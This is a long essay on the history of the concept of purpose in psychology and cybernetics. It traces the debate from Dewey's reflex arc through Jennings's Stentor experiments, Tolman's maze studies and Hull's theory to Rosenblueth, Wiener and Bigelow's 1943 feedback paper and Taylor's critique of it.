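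The reaping machine shows how much Dewey conceded. The farmer wants sheaves, and nobody supposes that the machine does, yet we can call the gathering of the grain a stimulus to the tying on the same grounds that we call the sight of corn a stimulus to the hen. Applying these terms correctly to the hen therefore cannot show that it has a goal of its own. An observer who infers a goal from a description of an animal in terms of stimulus and response has already assumed the goal in describing it that way.

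Dewey also gives no rule for choosing the end. Someone could regard the reaper as a device for using up twine, and each movement would still have its place in the sequence. Dewey names the reproduction of the species as the sitting hen's end, but an observer could equally name warming the eggs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later developed a theory that we attribute goals by taking a certain stance towards a system, but Dewey is only commenting on vocabulary in his footnote.

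It is also a remark about settled sequences, and Dewey describes the hesitating child differently. He says the end gives the child its motive for examining the light, and that before the child attends to the light in this way, it must have "an anticipatory sensation, an image" of the movements it might make and what each is worth. These are claims about what goes on in the child, and if they are true, the end belongs to the child however anyone describes the child.

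The 1896 paper gives two answers to the question of where ends come from. Dewey allows that the end may exist only in the description for the hen, the plant and the reaper, but he treats it as part of the activity for the child. His case for the child relies on what it is like to be in doubt, and he does not explain how an onlooker could tell a child weighing two courses from a mechanism stuck between two movements. He leaves open whether the end is real when he has only behaviour to go on, so the paper does not by itself prove that goals can be read from behaviour.

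### What anatomy can define without an end

Physiologists had most reason to object to Dewey's claim that a physical process contains nothing "which can be set off as stimulus". Dong and Chen (2022), in *Deweyan Reflex Arc*, are sympathetic to Dewey, but they point out that he offered no neuroanatomy and that the textbook definition of the reflex arc still conflicts with his view. That definition lists a receptor, a sensory neuron, an interneuron (which the knee jerk does not need), a motor neuron and an effector such as a muscle, but it does not mention an end.

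The English physiologist Charles Sherrington had gone further in lectures published in 1906. He described a stimulus as a change in the surroundings that releases energy stored in the organism, often far more than the change supplies. A match lighting Dewey's log also releases more energy than it supplies, so this alone does not distinguish a nerve from the log. But Sherrington added that a receptor makes its arc easier to excite by one kind of stimulus and harder by every other kind. This lets a physiologist say in purely physical terms which kind of event is the stimulus to a given arc.

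So Dewey's sentence is wrong as he wrote it, but he is right on the narrower point that anatomy does not settle whether the candle's light is now a stimulus to reaching or to drawing back. A complete account of the brain might show which movement will follow, but it would leave open whether that movement is a reach *for* the flame or one that merely stops there. Dewey can fairly say that this question is about an end. He also left himself a possible defence in his sixth footnote, where he left open whether even the terms "antecedent" and "consequent" contain some hidden reference to an end, though he did not pursue the question.

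Sherrington also conceded that the simple reflex, in which one receptor works one effector and the rest of the body takes no part, is probably a pure abstraction, because all parts of the nervous system are connected and the system is never completely at rest. He kept the idea as a convenient fiction. His concession supports Dewey's complaint that Baldwin had left out what a person was doing before the noise, but not the claim about ends, because the connections Sherrington had in mind were physical.

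Sherrington also kept the arc as his unit. He too used the word "co-ordination", but partly to mean the compounding of reflexes into patterns and sequences. On this view the reflexes come first and the organised act is built from them, whereas for Dewey the act comes first. Sherrington gave part of a lecture to the purposes of different types of reflex, but he had already defined the reflex without mentioning a purpose. That should have been impossible if Dewey's argument applied to arcs as well as to acts.

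In the same lecture Sherrington discussed cats from which he had removed the cerebrum. They snarled readily, and when given chloroform they made the cry that men and animals often make as it takes effect. He called such reactions "pseudaffective" and said the cry need not mean that any consciousness had survived. By Dewey's 1886 reasoning, the snarl would have been evidence of mind as long as it served the animal.

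### Titchener's warning

Titchener's best-known remark, that "function presupposes structure", was a reply to a Professor Caldwell, who had criticised his textbook, and not an attack on Dewey. Titchener made it in a footnote in *The Postulates of a Structural Psychology* (1898), where he cites Dewey's paper with approval and calls it "especially valuable" for its connection with Angell and Moore's experiments. Even so, textbook history often sets Dewey against Titchener, and Dong and Chen write that Dewey never responded to Titchener's "attacks".

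Titchener's argument still bears on Dewey's. He compared psychology with biology, in which an anatomist finds out what parts there are and a physiologist finds out what they do. He wanted psychologists to concentrate on the anatomy of the mind for the time being. He feared that anyone who took up function too early might slip into teleological explanation, which he considered fatal to scientific progress. His example was physiology's revival of vitalism, the belief that living things depend on some special force. *Soul and Body* would also have served as an example, because in it Dewey declares that "Organ presupposes function" and moves from the usefulness of a reflex to the presence of a soul.

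Titchener, in *Structural and Functional Psychology* (1899), gave an example of how this mistake happens. The German philosopher Johann Friedrich Herbart had a theory of how ideas fuse, which implied that a note and its octave should be very easy to tell apart when sounded together. Herbart reported that they were, although he was a gifted musician and Titchener thought the report was plainly false. Titchener did not doubt Herbart's good faith. Herbart had looked inward with the theory already in mind and observed what it predicted. Someone who watches an animal with a goal already in mind for it could make the same mistake.

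This only partly answers Dewey. Titchener agreed that his elements, bare sensations and simple feelings, are abstractions that nobody experiences alone, but he insisted that they are real constituents of the mind, as single tones are of a chord. A psychologist who combined them under the right conditions should get back the whole adult mind and nothing more. This is a clear test, but Titchener stated the result as a guarantee and did not carry out the test. Angell, in *The Relation of Structural and Functional Psychology to Philosophy* (1903), objected that "structure" in psychology cannot mean an arrangement in space, as it does in anatomy, and Titchener himself had called the comparison a metaphor.

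His principle is harder to reject when the structure is a body, because a hen cannot peck without nerves and muscles. But an observer can learn much about what pecking achieves before knowing how the nerves produce it. Titchener allowed for this when he wrote that knowledge of structure and knowledge of function each depend on progress in the other.

### Backe's charge

Backe, in *The Divided Psychology of John Dewey* (2000), raises a deeper objection to the idea of coordination itself, arguing that it rests on a metaphysical intuition about causes that Dewey carried over from his idealism of the 1880s. According to this intuition, nothing would connect two psychological states if they were separate events, even if one caused the other. For one state to lead to another, the two must merge and be, "in a mystical sense, identical". Backe thinks Dewey's psychology was therefore never really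 a form of behaviourism, since the behaviourists were content to treat stimulus and response as separate events.

The charge looks right about the burn. Dewey treats the burn as the original seeing in an altered form, but he offers no evidence against James's chain of separate experiences.

It does much less to undermine the claim that stimulus and response are roles. Dewey says that his account of settled sequences applies equally well to a self-binding reaper, whose separate metal parts push one another and do not need to merge. A reader can therefore reject the intuition about causes and still hold that we call an event a stimulus because of its place in a process that serves an end.

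### Later readers

Brown reports in *John Dewey's Logic of Science* (2012) that a vote reported in 1943 ranked Dewey's article first among those from the *Psychological Review*'s first 50 years. It is hard to say how much the vote means. Manicas, in *American Social Science*, argues that the classical pragmatists, including Dewey, had almost no influence on the human sciences in the United States. Both may be right, because psychologists can admire a paper without changing how they work.

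The paper still has readers in cognitive science, including, according to Dong and Chen, Anthony Chemero, Andy Clark and Shaun Gallagher. Enactive writers, who treat perceiving as something an animal does in dealing with its surroundings, can find support in Dewey's remark that the child begins by looking and not with a sensation of light. The paper gives them less support on the role of the surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes Dewey's organisms as continuously interacting with their environments, but in 1896 he mentions the environment chiefly as the outside pressure to which his opponents appeal. He places the circuit within experience. Anyone who wants to explain behaviour without inner representations will also have trouble with the child's "image" of its possible movements.

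That image is the nearest Dewey comes to predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce its prediction errors. Dong and Chen say that Clark has reinterpreted Dewey's circuit in these terms, and that it now takes the form of Bayesian models, which revise probabilities as evidence comes in. Dewey's own account has no probabilities or measure of error, and it brings in anticipation only when an act has run into conflict, not all the time.

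Dong and Chen claim that Dewey's version of the reflex concerns living animals, while the standard version suits dead ones, and that Dewey's version requires a brain. But a headless frog that wipes off acid is alive, and Dewey relied on such a frog in 1886, when he wrote that the brain is no more the organ of mind than the spinal cord. In 1896 he extended his account of settled sequences to plants and farm machinery. Dong and Chen also trace his idea to the seventeenth-century physician Thomas Willis, who compared nervous action to light radiating from the brain. They base this on a resemblance between the two men's ideas and offer no evidence that Dewey took anything from Willis.

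## Defining purpose by what an animal does, 1899–1948

Dewey never explained how an onlooker could tell a hesitating child from a mechanism stuck between two movements. Over the next fifty years, biologists and psychologists tried to settle such questions by listing features of behaviour that anyone could observe. They disagreed about whether these features constitute purpose or are only evidence of it, and about whether ordinary reflexes and habits could produce all of them.

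### Loeb's caterpillars and Jennings's Stentor

Jacques Loeb, a German-born physiologist working in the United States, thought that much behaviour that seems purposive consists of tropisms, movements forced on an animal by light, gravity or chemicals. In his account, when light falls on one side of an animal drawn to light, the muscles on its two sides work unequally and turn its body until both sides receive the same amount of light. The muscles then work equally, and the animal moves straight towards the source without any desire to reach it.

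Loeb's best-known example was a caterpillar that climbs in spring to the tips of branches, where the first buds open. It follows the light, although it seems to be looking for food. Loeb separated the supposed goal, food, from the light that normally accompanies it by putting caterpillars in a glass tube with one end towards a window and leaving food behind them. They stayed at the window end and starved.

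The American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings had opposed this theory since 1899, and in 1904 he began a series of papers testing whether lower organisms react as it requires. *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal, does not. When it meets an irritant, it backs away, turns towards the side opposite its mouth and swims off on a new course. If the new course is no better, it repeats the manoeuvre. It turns to the same side wherever the irritant is, so it cannot be steering by the difference between its two sides.

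Jennings found more varied behaviour in *Stentor roeselii*, a single-celled animal that lives attached by its foot inside a tube of mucus and draws in food on a current made by its hair-like cilia. In *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906), he described directing a fine jet of water at one. It contracted into its tube, came out about half a minute later, and did not react when he repeated the jet. Jennings ruled out fatigue because a *Stentor* would keep contracting for an hour or more under a stronger stimulus. He also ruled out dulled senses, because one that had stopped contracting at light touches would still bend away from them.

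He then released a cloud of carmine, a red powder, into the current that carried food to the animal's mouth. The Stentor usually went through five stages:

1. It carried on feeding and swallowed some of the grains.
2. It bent to one side, often several times.
3. It briefly reversed the beat of its cilia, which drove the grains away.
4. It contracted into its tube for about half a minute.
5. After ten or fifteen minutes of repeated contractions, it broke its attachment, swam away and made a new tube elsewhere.

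Jennings gave most weight to the change between the fourth and fifth stages, when the Stentor came out of its tube, met the carmine again and contracted at once instead of going back to bending. The stimulus and the surroundings were the same as at the start, and he could see no change in the animal's structure, so he concluded that its internal physiological state had changed. He thought five different reactions required at least five such states. This is a problem for any theory that derives an animal's movements only from its anatomy and the forces acting on it at that moment.

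Jennings also held that each new reaction began because the previous ones had failed to get rid of the irritant. This is harder to establish because the experiment does not separate failure from continuing irritation, since both last as long as the carmine keeps coming. A cell whose state shifted as irritation built up could go through much the same series. Jennings put "tries" in quotation marks and added in a footnote that he was not claiming that the Stentor perceives that a reaction has failed. He compared the changes with learning in higher animals but said that they seemed to fade quickly and that nobody had properly measured how long they lasted.

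Another of his animals shows how easily an observer can name the wrong goal. *Didinium* catches *Paramecium* by boring into it with its mouth, which looks like hunting. But Jennings watched dozens of them bore the same way at the bottom and sides of a glass dish. They also tried it on water plants and on each other. He concluded that *Didinium* tries to pierce whatever solid thing it meets, and eats *Paramecium* because that is what it usually manages to pierce.

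### McDougall's four marks

The British psychologist William McDougall turned features like these into a general test. In a chapter that he added to *An Introduction to Social Psychology* a few years after its publication in 1908, he listed four marks that separate behaviour from mechanical movement:

1. The creature persists. Obstacles make it try harder, and it stops only when it reaches its end.
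2. It varies its movements for as long as the obstacle remains.
3. The whole organism takes part, whereas in a reflex only a limb may move.
4. When the situation recurs, the creature usually reaches the end more efficiently than before.

Pflüger's headless frog, which switched feet, has the first two of McDougall's marks. The third seems to exclude it, because McDougall gives the reflex movement of a limb as his example of what does not count. But that exclusion is hard to apply to Lewes's frogs, some of which leaned their bodies over to rub the sore spot.

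McDougall called the marks "purely objective", but he wrote that calling behaviour purposive implies that it has an inner side like our own experience of striving. He expected readers to object that a lowly animal has no idea of its goal, and he answered that people often have very little idea of theirs. Someone with an irritated throat, for example, reaches for a glass of water with only the sketchiest thought of the result. If human foresight can be that vague, an animal's can be vaguer still, and McDougall thought that even the lowliest animals probably have some dim anticipation of change.

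The example of the glass of water shows that purpose needs no detailed picture of the end, but not that a Stentor anticipates anything. McDougall offers no observation that would distinguish a very dim anticipation from none. His case against treating all striving as mechanical is weaker still. He refers readers elsewhere for the full argument and says here only that the mechanical view would make ethics pointless, which is a reason to dislike that view but no evidence against it.

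### Perry on tendency, adaptation and docility

McDougall also claimed that persistent striving is "quite incapable of being described" in mechanical language. The Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry showed how some of it could be described that way. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), he argued that an act happens for the sake of a result only if it happens because it leads to that result and not to another. A process therefore does not have a purpose just because it heads towards a notable result. A rolling ball slows to a stop and cooling water turns to ice, but being at rest or frozen does nothing to bring these changes about.

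Perry then considered what he called compensatory adjustment, in which an organism responds to an outside disturbance in a way that restores its earlier state. He wrote this as *O*₁ + *E*a − *O*r = *O*₁, where *O*₁ is the organism's normal state, *E*a is the effect of the environment and *O*r is the organism's response. The equation holds only if the response cancels the disturbance, so when the disturbance changes, the response must change to match it. His examples include coughing up a particle, breathing faster when the muscles give off too much carbon dioxide, and growing a callus. An ordinary clock runs down, but one that rewound itself whenever its spring ran slack would resemble an organism in this respect.

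An experimenter can test this by varying the disturbance and seeing whether the response changes to offset it. This account also removes one reason to think that persistence needs a mind, since a self-winding clock persists without one. The philosopher Richard Taylor later remarked that Perry had anticipated the cyberneticians, who explained purpose by control mechanisms of this kind.

Perry thought purpose required more than adaptation. He had provisionally defined a purposive action as one that happens because it agrees with what the agent expects, and an adaptation such as a callus grows without any expectation. In 1918 he therefore turned to docility, meaning readiness to learn. A docile animal has some lasting drive, tries various acts, and keeps the ones that satisfy that drive. By 1921 his account was openly behaviouristic. It treated expecting something as a bodily readiness to deal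 with it, so that an expectation could in principle be observed. Fixing Psychology's *The once and future behaviorism* (2014), a set of notes on the 1921 paper, praises the paper overall but criticises Perry for leaning too far towards stimulus and response even though he knew Dewey's criticism of the reflex arc.

### Tolman makes the marks into the purpose

The American psychologist Edward Chace Tolman had read McDougall for a course that Perry taught, and he combined the two men's ideas into a definition he could use in a laboratory. In *Instinct and Purpose* he had already said that he was interested in "how purpose works rather than in how it feels". In 1925 he proposed that behaviour is purposive when we cannot describe it fully without mentioning a goal. For example, a rat may keep heading for the same food despite different obstacles, change direction when the food is somewhere else,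 and stop when the food is gone.

Tolman's 1932 book, *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men*, defined purpose by persistence and docility. The animal must keep trying until it reaches some end, and it must be ready to pick out better routes, gradually or suddenly. A contemporary reviewer noted that on this definition experiments can show purpose even in *Paramecium*. The reviewer also reported that Tolman studied behaviour as whole acts, such as running to a food box, and thought these had properties that nobody could yet work out from the underlying physiology.

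Docility is needed as well as persistence to distinguish a rat's behaviour from the movement of water. The psychologist Albert Weiss compared purposive behaviour with rain. Virtually every drop reaches the ocean, and we could call this its purpose, but we would mean only that it gets there. The Yale psychologist Clark Hull quoted the comparison with approval in *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (1937). Water flows round stones, so it has a sort of persistence. But it does not learn a shorter route to a place it has reached before, as a rat often does.

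Tolman's list of the marks of purpose is close to McDougall's, but in *Behaviorism and purpose* (1925) he explained how their views differ. McDougall infers a purpose in the animal's mind from the marks, whereas Tolman says that the marks *are* the purpose. If a rat persists and learns in the required way, McDougall can still ask whether it really strives for the food, and he answers by analogy with human experience. For Tolman, observing the behaviour settles the question, so he would have to credit a machine with purpose, in the same sense, if it persisted and learned as the rat does.

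In a later supplement to *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, McDougall complained that American psychologists were studying "drives", "sets" and "incentives" but gave goal-seeking only "partial and grudging" recognition. They would not say outright, for instance, that a drive is an active striving towards a goal.

### Rats that learned without food

Ritchie (1964), one of Tolman's collaborators, credits him in the memoir *Edward Chace Tolman* with being the first to recognise that understanding animal behaviour requires studying purpose and knowledge by experiment. Jennings and Perry have some claim to share this credit, but Tolman's group did far more of the experiments.

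In 1930 Tolman and his student Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze of 14 T-shaped junctions once a day. The first group found food at the end every day, the second never did, and the third did only from the eleventh day onwards.

| Group | Food in the maze | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Always fed | Every day | Errors fell steadily |
| Never fed | None | Improved a little |
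| Fed late | From day 11 | Improved a little until day 11, then as good as the always-fed group on day 12 |

Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on the original data, shows the third group catching up by day 12, after a single run that ended in food. Ormrod (2008) notes that this group then outperformed the rats that had found food from the start. The result was hard to reconcile with Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that animals learn an act because a reward follows it. The late-fed rats must have learned most of the maze without food, and they used that knowledge only when they had a reason to.

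But Ormrod also notes that rats improved somewhat even without food. A critic could say that something else was rewarding them a little, perhaps being lifted out of the maze at the end, and that the food then made them act on habits these smaller rewards had already formed. The experiment shows that learning does not need food at the end, but it is weaker evidence that learning needs no reward at all.

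It also creates a difficulty for Tolman. For ten days the late-fed rats ran much like those that never found food, so nobody watching them could have seen how much they knew. If purpose and knowledge are simply features of behaviour, it is odd that an animal can know something its behaviour does not show. Tolman could say the knowledge consists in what the rat *would* do if it found food. But then an observer has to infer that knowledge, which makes Tolman's method closer to McDougall's than Tolman's definition suggests, although Tolman infers a disposition to act rather than an experience.

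### The sunburst maze

In 1946 Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish tested whether rats learn where food is or only which way to turn. During training, a rat crossed a round table, entered an alley on the far side and followed it through several turns to a food box, which lay ahead of the table and to the right. After 12 runs over four nights, the experimenters blocked the alley and added 18 new paths that spread out from the table.

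WVAS (2013), a radio station, published an essay that sets out what each theory predicts. A rat that had learned only a rewarded movement should take path 9 or 10, the paths most like the old alley. A rat that knew where the food was should take a path that pointed towards it, such as path 6. The rats tried a few inches of several paths before choosing one. Most did not choose path 6, the choice that made the experiment famous, but 36 per cent did, far more than the one in eighteen expected by chance. The next most popular was path 1, which led towards the side of the room where the food had been.

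The experimenters also left a lamp in place near the food box during the test, where it had shone down the last stretch of the alley in training. A rat that had learned to run towards the light could therefore pick path 6 without knowing where anything was, much as Loeb's caterpillars reached the buds without looking for food. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to move or remove the lamp. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* warns that textbooks leave out the follow-up studies, so readers take the result as final, although research on the subject has been far from simple. It cites one critic who argued in 1996 that the idea of a cognitive map was no longer useful, and another who wanted to drop the assumption that mammals can form one.

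The 1946 paper argued for an "expectancy theory", which held that the rat learns to expect food at a certain place. Tolman introduced the term "cognitive map" in 1948, in *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men*, and many later readers took that article as his break with behaviourism. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that these readers project later psychology onto the article, and that Tolman was continuing an old dispute among behaviourists.

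### Hull's early bite of food

Hull took the opposing view in that dispute. In *Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms* (1930), he complained that belief in "disembodied behavior functions or spirits" still affected how scientists thought about complex behaviour. He accepted that rats seem to expect food, but wanted to derive that appearance from conditioned responses.

Hull's explanation begins with a rat that has run to food several times. Eating involves chewing, swallowing and salivating, and a running rat can do only a small part of this, such as salivating slightly. The rat is hungry from the start of the maze, and because it has eaten while hungry, hunger can come to trigger this small part of eating earlier and earlier in the run. Hull called it the fractional anticipatory goal response. The rat feels itself making the response, and this feeling is a new stimulus that lasts throughout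 the run, so it can become linked to the turns that lead to food. UTEP's *Clark Hull* gives the case of a rat that seems to know that turning right in a T-maze will bring a reward. Hull's account explains this apparent knowledge of the future by the early eating response.

Hull extended the idea to changes of route. If several routes have led to the same goal in the past, the anticipatory response becomes linked to the first steps of all of them. When something blocks the usual route, the next strongest habit takes over. The animal can therefore keep pursuing the goal by different means without a mental map. Gondra (2009), who worked from Hull's unpublished manuscripts, found that Hull arrived at the anticipatory response while trying to explain the German Gestalt psychologists' claim that goals attract. Since he built the mechanism to produce what his opponents had described, we should expect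 it to do so.

The sunburst maze is a harder test of Hull's account, because the rats had never run along path 6. Hull could appeal to everything a rat has learned by moving about in open spaces, where many different paths lead to the same spot. Lotze had made the same appeal to practice, and it is hard to test without knowing what the rat has practised. Latent learning required another addition to Hull's theory. By 1952 he allowed the size of a reward to affect how vigorously an animal acts on a habit, which would explain a sudden improvement once food appeared.

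With each change, Hull's theory made more of the same predictions as Tolman's. The theories still differed in principle, because an experimenter can look for salivation or chewing in a rat. But if these responses may be too slight for anyone to detect, they are causes as hidden as Tolman's expectations.

### Skinner's reflex without an arc

B. F. Skinner avoided hidden causes of both kinds. In *The Concept of the Reflex in the Description of Behavior*, Skinner (1931) defined a reflex as an observed correlation between a stimulus and a response. On this definition, discoveries about the nerves connecting them would add to our knowledge of the reflex but not change what it is. Verplanck (1954), in *Burrhus F. Skinner*, quotes Skinner's later summary, "A reflex is not an arc". Skinner meant that a psychologist can describe how stimulus and response go together without mentioning nerves or ends.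 Dewey might have written the same sentence, but he would have meant that stimulus and response are parts of an act with an end.

Defining the reflex as a correlation between stimulus and response answers Dewey better than the anatomists had. An experimenter can find out which of the many events around an animal is the stimulus by changing them one at a time and seeing which changes the response. Such a correlation leaves something out, though, because Jennings's Stentor reacted to the same carmine in five different ways. Skinner dealt with this by treating hunger, emotion and conditioning as changes in the *strength* of a reflex, which an experimenter can also measure. On this view, a rat that has gone without food is more likely to make certain responses, but it does not make them for the sake of food.

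Skinner reintroduced ends in another way when he had to decide which movements count as the same response. By 1938 he was counting any movement that pressed the lever as the same response, whether the rat used a paw or its nose. This classifies movements by their result, as Dewey had said we must. Skinner could reply that the result is only an observable click of the lever, and that he has attributed no aim to the rat.

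### What the mazes could decide

The latent learning experiment is strong evidence against the view that a rat learns a fixed chain of movements only when food rewards them. The sunburst maze would also have supported the claim that rats know the direction of food, but the lamp makes that conclusion unreliable. Neither experiment could rule out a theory like Hull's, which kept changing to accommodate such results.

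No maze experiment could settle the disagreement between Tolman and McDougall, because both expected a purposive rat to persist, vary its route and improve.

The experimenters could have done more to test whether the rats were running *for* the food. They took that for granted and tested what the rats knew about getting to it. The late-fed rats sped up after finding food, but they had eaten it in the maze, so eating could have strengthened the habit of running there. Later "outcome devaluation" experiments avoided this problem by making the food unattractive away from the task, then checking whether the animal still worked for it.

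## Purpose as negative feedback, 1943–1971

While Tolman and Hull argued about rat behaviour, engineers were building machines that corrected their own course towards a target. McDougall had claimed that nobody could describe persistent striving in mechanical language, but these machines seemed to persist. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) concluded that purpose was a sound scientific concept that applied to a homing torpedo as well as to a cat. Arturo Rosenblueth was a Mexican physiologist at Harvard, Norbert Wiener a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Julian Bigelow an engineer.

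Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a present state and an intended one. Engineers had long used this kind of control, which they called negative feedback. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, describes the governor that James Watt invented for steam engines in 1788. The engine spins a pair of metal balls. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and work a valve that lets in less steam, and if it slows down, they drop and the valve lets in more.

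Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow extended this picture to animals and people. According to Gaian Systems' *Organism and Artifact*, the anthropologist Margaret Mead later called their essay "the first great paper on cybernetics". Cybernetics was Wiener's name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

### The classification of 1943

Rosenblueth and colleagues began by setting out a behaviouristic method, which examines an object's output and how that output relates to input, and deliberately leaves out the object's structure. Output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and input is any outside event that modifies the object. They called the study of structure "functional" analysis. Dewey had used "function" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean the part an event plays in an act.

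In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. This definition covers almost everything, so they subdivided behaviour with a series of distinctions, each splitting one side of the previous one.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object itself supply the energy for its output? | Active | Passive: a thrown object, a bird soaring on the wind |
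| If active, can we interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: lifting a glass to drink, a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless, or random: a roulette wheel |
| If purposeful, do signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is going on? | Teleological: a machine that steers by the light it is chasing | Non-teleological: a snake striking at a frog |
| If teleological, does the behaviour anticipate where the goal will be? | Predictive: a cat heading off a running mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

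The cat makes a first-order prediction because it has to predict only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires a second-order prediction, of both the target's path and the stone's, and shooting with a sling or a bow requires a higher order still. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested, without experimental support, that rats and dogs probably cannot manage third- or fourth-order predictions and that this might be part of what separates them from human beings.

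"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first separates active from passive behaviour and allows only active behaviour to be purposeful. It classes a soaring bird as passive because the wind supplies the energy. This implies, though the paper does not mention it, that a hawk soaring in search of prey has no purpose until it flaps its wings. The same problem arises for a sailing ship that holds its course, which is awkward because Wiener named cybernetics after the Greek word for a steersman.

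The argument rests mostly on the second distinction, between purposeful and purposeless behaviour. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and a goal is a final condition in which the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw that readers would find "may be interpreted" hopelessly vague. They answered that we know purpose from our own voluntary acts, where it is a physiological fact. A man who decides to drink from a glass chooses that result, not which muscles to contract or in what order. They thought physiologists had failed to explain voluntary action for this reason, since stimulating the motor area of the brain activates the outgoing pathways but not a purpose.

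Awareness of one's own purpose is an odd foundation for a method that considers only inputs and outputs. A man knows that he means to drink because he is the one drinking. Nobody has that kind of access to a torpedo, so an observer cannot use the man's awareness to decide which machines to call purposeful.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) used examples to distinguish purposeful machines from others. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its movement is not directed toward any particular final condition. A gun can be used for a purpose, but hitting a target is not part of how it works, since it can also be fired at random. The paper called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful". If the target ship turns, the torpedo turns after it, while a shell already in flight continues on its path. An observer can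 see this difference without knowing how either works inside.

They argued that the differences between organisms and machines do not affect how we should classify behaviour. Organisms consist largely of proteins and machines largely of metal. A television receiver builds up its picture one point at a time, whereas the eye uses about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods at once. Whether scientists should always study organisms and machines by the same methods would depend, they wrote, on whether one group turned out to have some quality that the other lacked, and nobody had found one so far.

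### Narrowing teleology to feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their definition of purposeful behaviour was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless". To make it more precise, they restricted the word "teleological" to purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, that is, by the difference between the object's present state and the final state. In positive feedback, the returning signal adds to the original one without correcting anything.

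The narrower definition answers an old objection to teleology, that it makes a later event the cause of an earlier one. The torpedo turns because of signals that reach it now, not because of a future collision. It also counts against Dewey's 1886 argument that the headless frog's act must involve something more than matter because "the necessary end" determined it, since the torpedo's course depends on its end in a legitimate sense and the torpedo is made only of matter.

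They were less consistent about fast movements. They wrote that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require" negative feedback, but in the same paragraph they gave examples of purposeful behaviour without it. A snake gets no signals from the frog once its strike has begun, and someone can set a machine to run into a lamp even if the machine cannot detect light. They qualified the requirement by saying that signals from the goal are necessary "at some time". The snake meets this weaker requirement, since it presumably saw the frog before it struck, but the machine does not, unless we count what the person who aimed it saw.

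Their best evidence was a similarity between the ways that machines and some patients miss their goals. A machine steering towards a moving light may overshoot. It then corrects more strongly and overshoots further on the other side, and the swings grow until it misses the light altogether. Patients with disease of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, look normal at rest, but when they carry a glass of water to their mouths, the hand swings more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The analogy does not prove this, but it turned their definition of purpose into a hypothesis that neurologists could investigate, whereas Tolman's and McDougall's definitions had not led to one.

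### The exchange with Taylor

Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948) led readers, including the American philosopher Richard Taylor, back to the earlier paper. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), Taylor found the earlier paper original and provocative but objected to nearly every definition in it.

One complaint was that the definitions are too broad. If behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, then a still object behaves whenever the things around it move. This matters little by itself, because a still object supplies no energy and so counts as passive. The definition of a goal has a more serious problem. Taylor pointed out that Rosenblueth and colleagues never explained "correlation", and he took them to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relation. But almost any process ends in some relation to something else. A clock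 that runs down at midnight reaches a final condition that coincides in time with another event, yet Rosenblueth and colleagues classed clocks as non-purposeful. They reasoned that there is no final condition "toward which the movement of the clock strives", but this relies on the idea of striving, which the definition was supposed to explain.

Taylor also objected to the phrase "may be interpreted". An observer can interpret nearly anything as directed to a goal, so the phrase appears to let the observer decide what the purpose is. Taylor suspected that people who name the goal of an inanimate process are relying on human purposes without acknowledging it. Restricting the definition to negative feedback does not obviously help, because the narrower definition measures error from "the final state interpreted as the purpose". An engineer must specify the goal before he can measure the error.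 The reaping machine in Dewey's footnote had raised the same difficulty.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same volume, without Bigelow. They held that for purpose to be of any use in science, we must be able to recognise it from the act, not from theories about what the actor is made of. Behaviour that shows purpose in an animal therefore also shows it in a machine. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a driver.

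For the man on the road there is very little difference. He should jump the same way in either case, and if he does, the car will swerve after him. The example is therefore a good answer to anyone who thinks that talk of purpose adds nothing to our predictions about machines. It is a poorer answer to Taylor, because the purpose is described as clear from the start. A driver who only wants to frighten the man will follow him just as closely, and the two chases will look the same until he brakes at the last moment. Taylor could also agree that the *behaviour* needs only one analysis and still deny that purpose consists of behaviour.

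In his rejoinder he did deny it. He granted that the reply had removed some of the difficulties, and he accepted the complaint that he had never said what he took purpose to be. On his account, an agent acts purposively when it desires something and believes that its action will help to bring that thing about. People have to infer one another's purposes from behaviour, but they don't have to observe themselves to know their own. This last point is hard to reconcile with a purely behaviouristic definition, but it agrees with what Rosenblueth and colleagues had said in 1943 about the man and his glass.

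Taylor's account also has a weakness. He did not want to restrict purpose to conscious planning, so he used "belief" broadly. He said that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold, even if he had never thought about the chair. But if belief requires so little, somebody could say that the torpedo believes the ship is to port. Taylor needed to explain what the sitter has and the torpedo lacks, and it could not be conscious thought about the chair, because the sitter had none. McDougall had the same problem with foresight.

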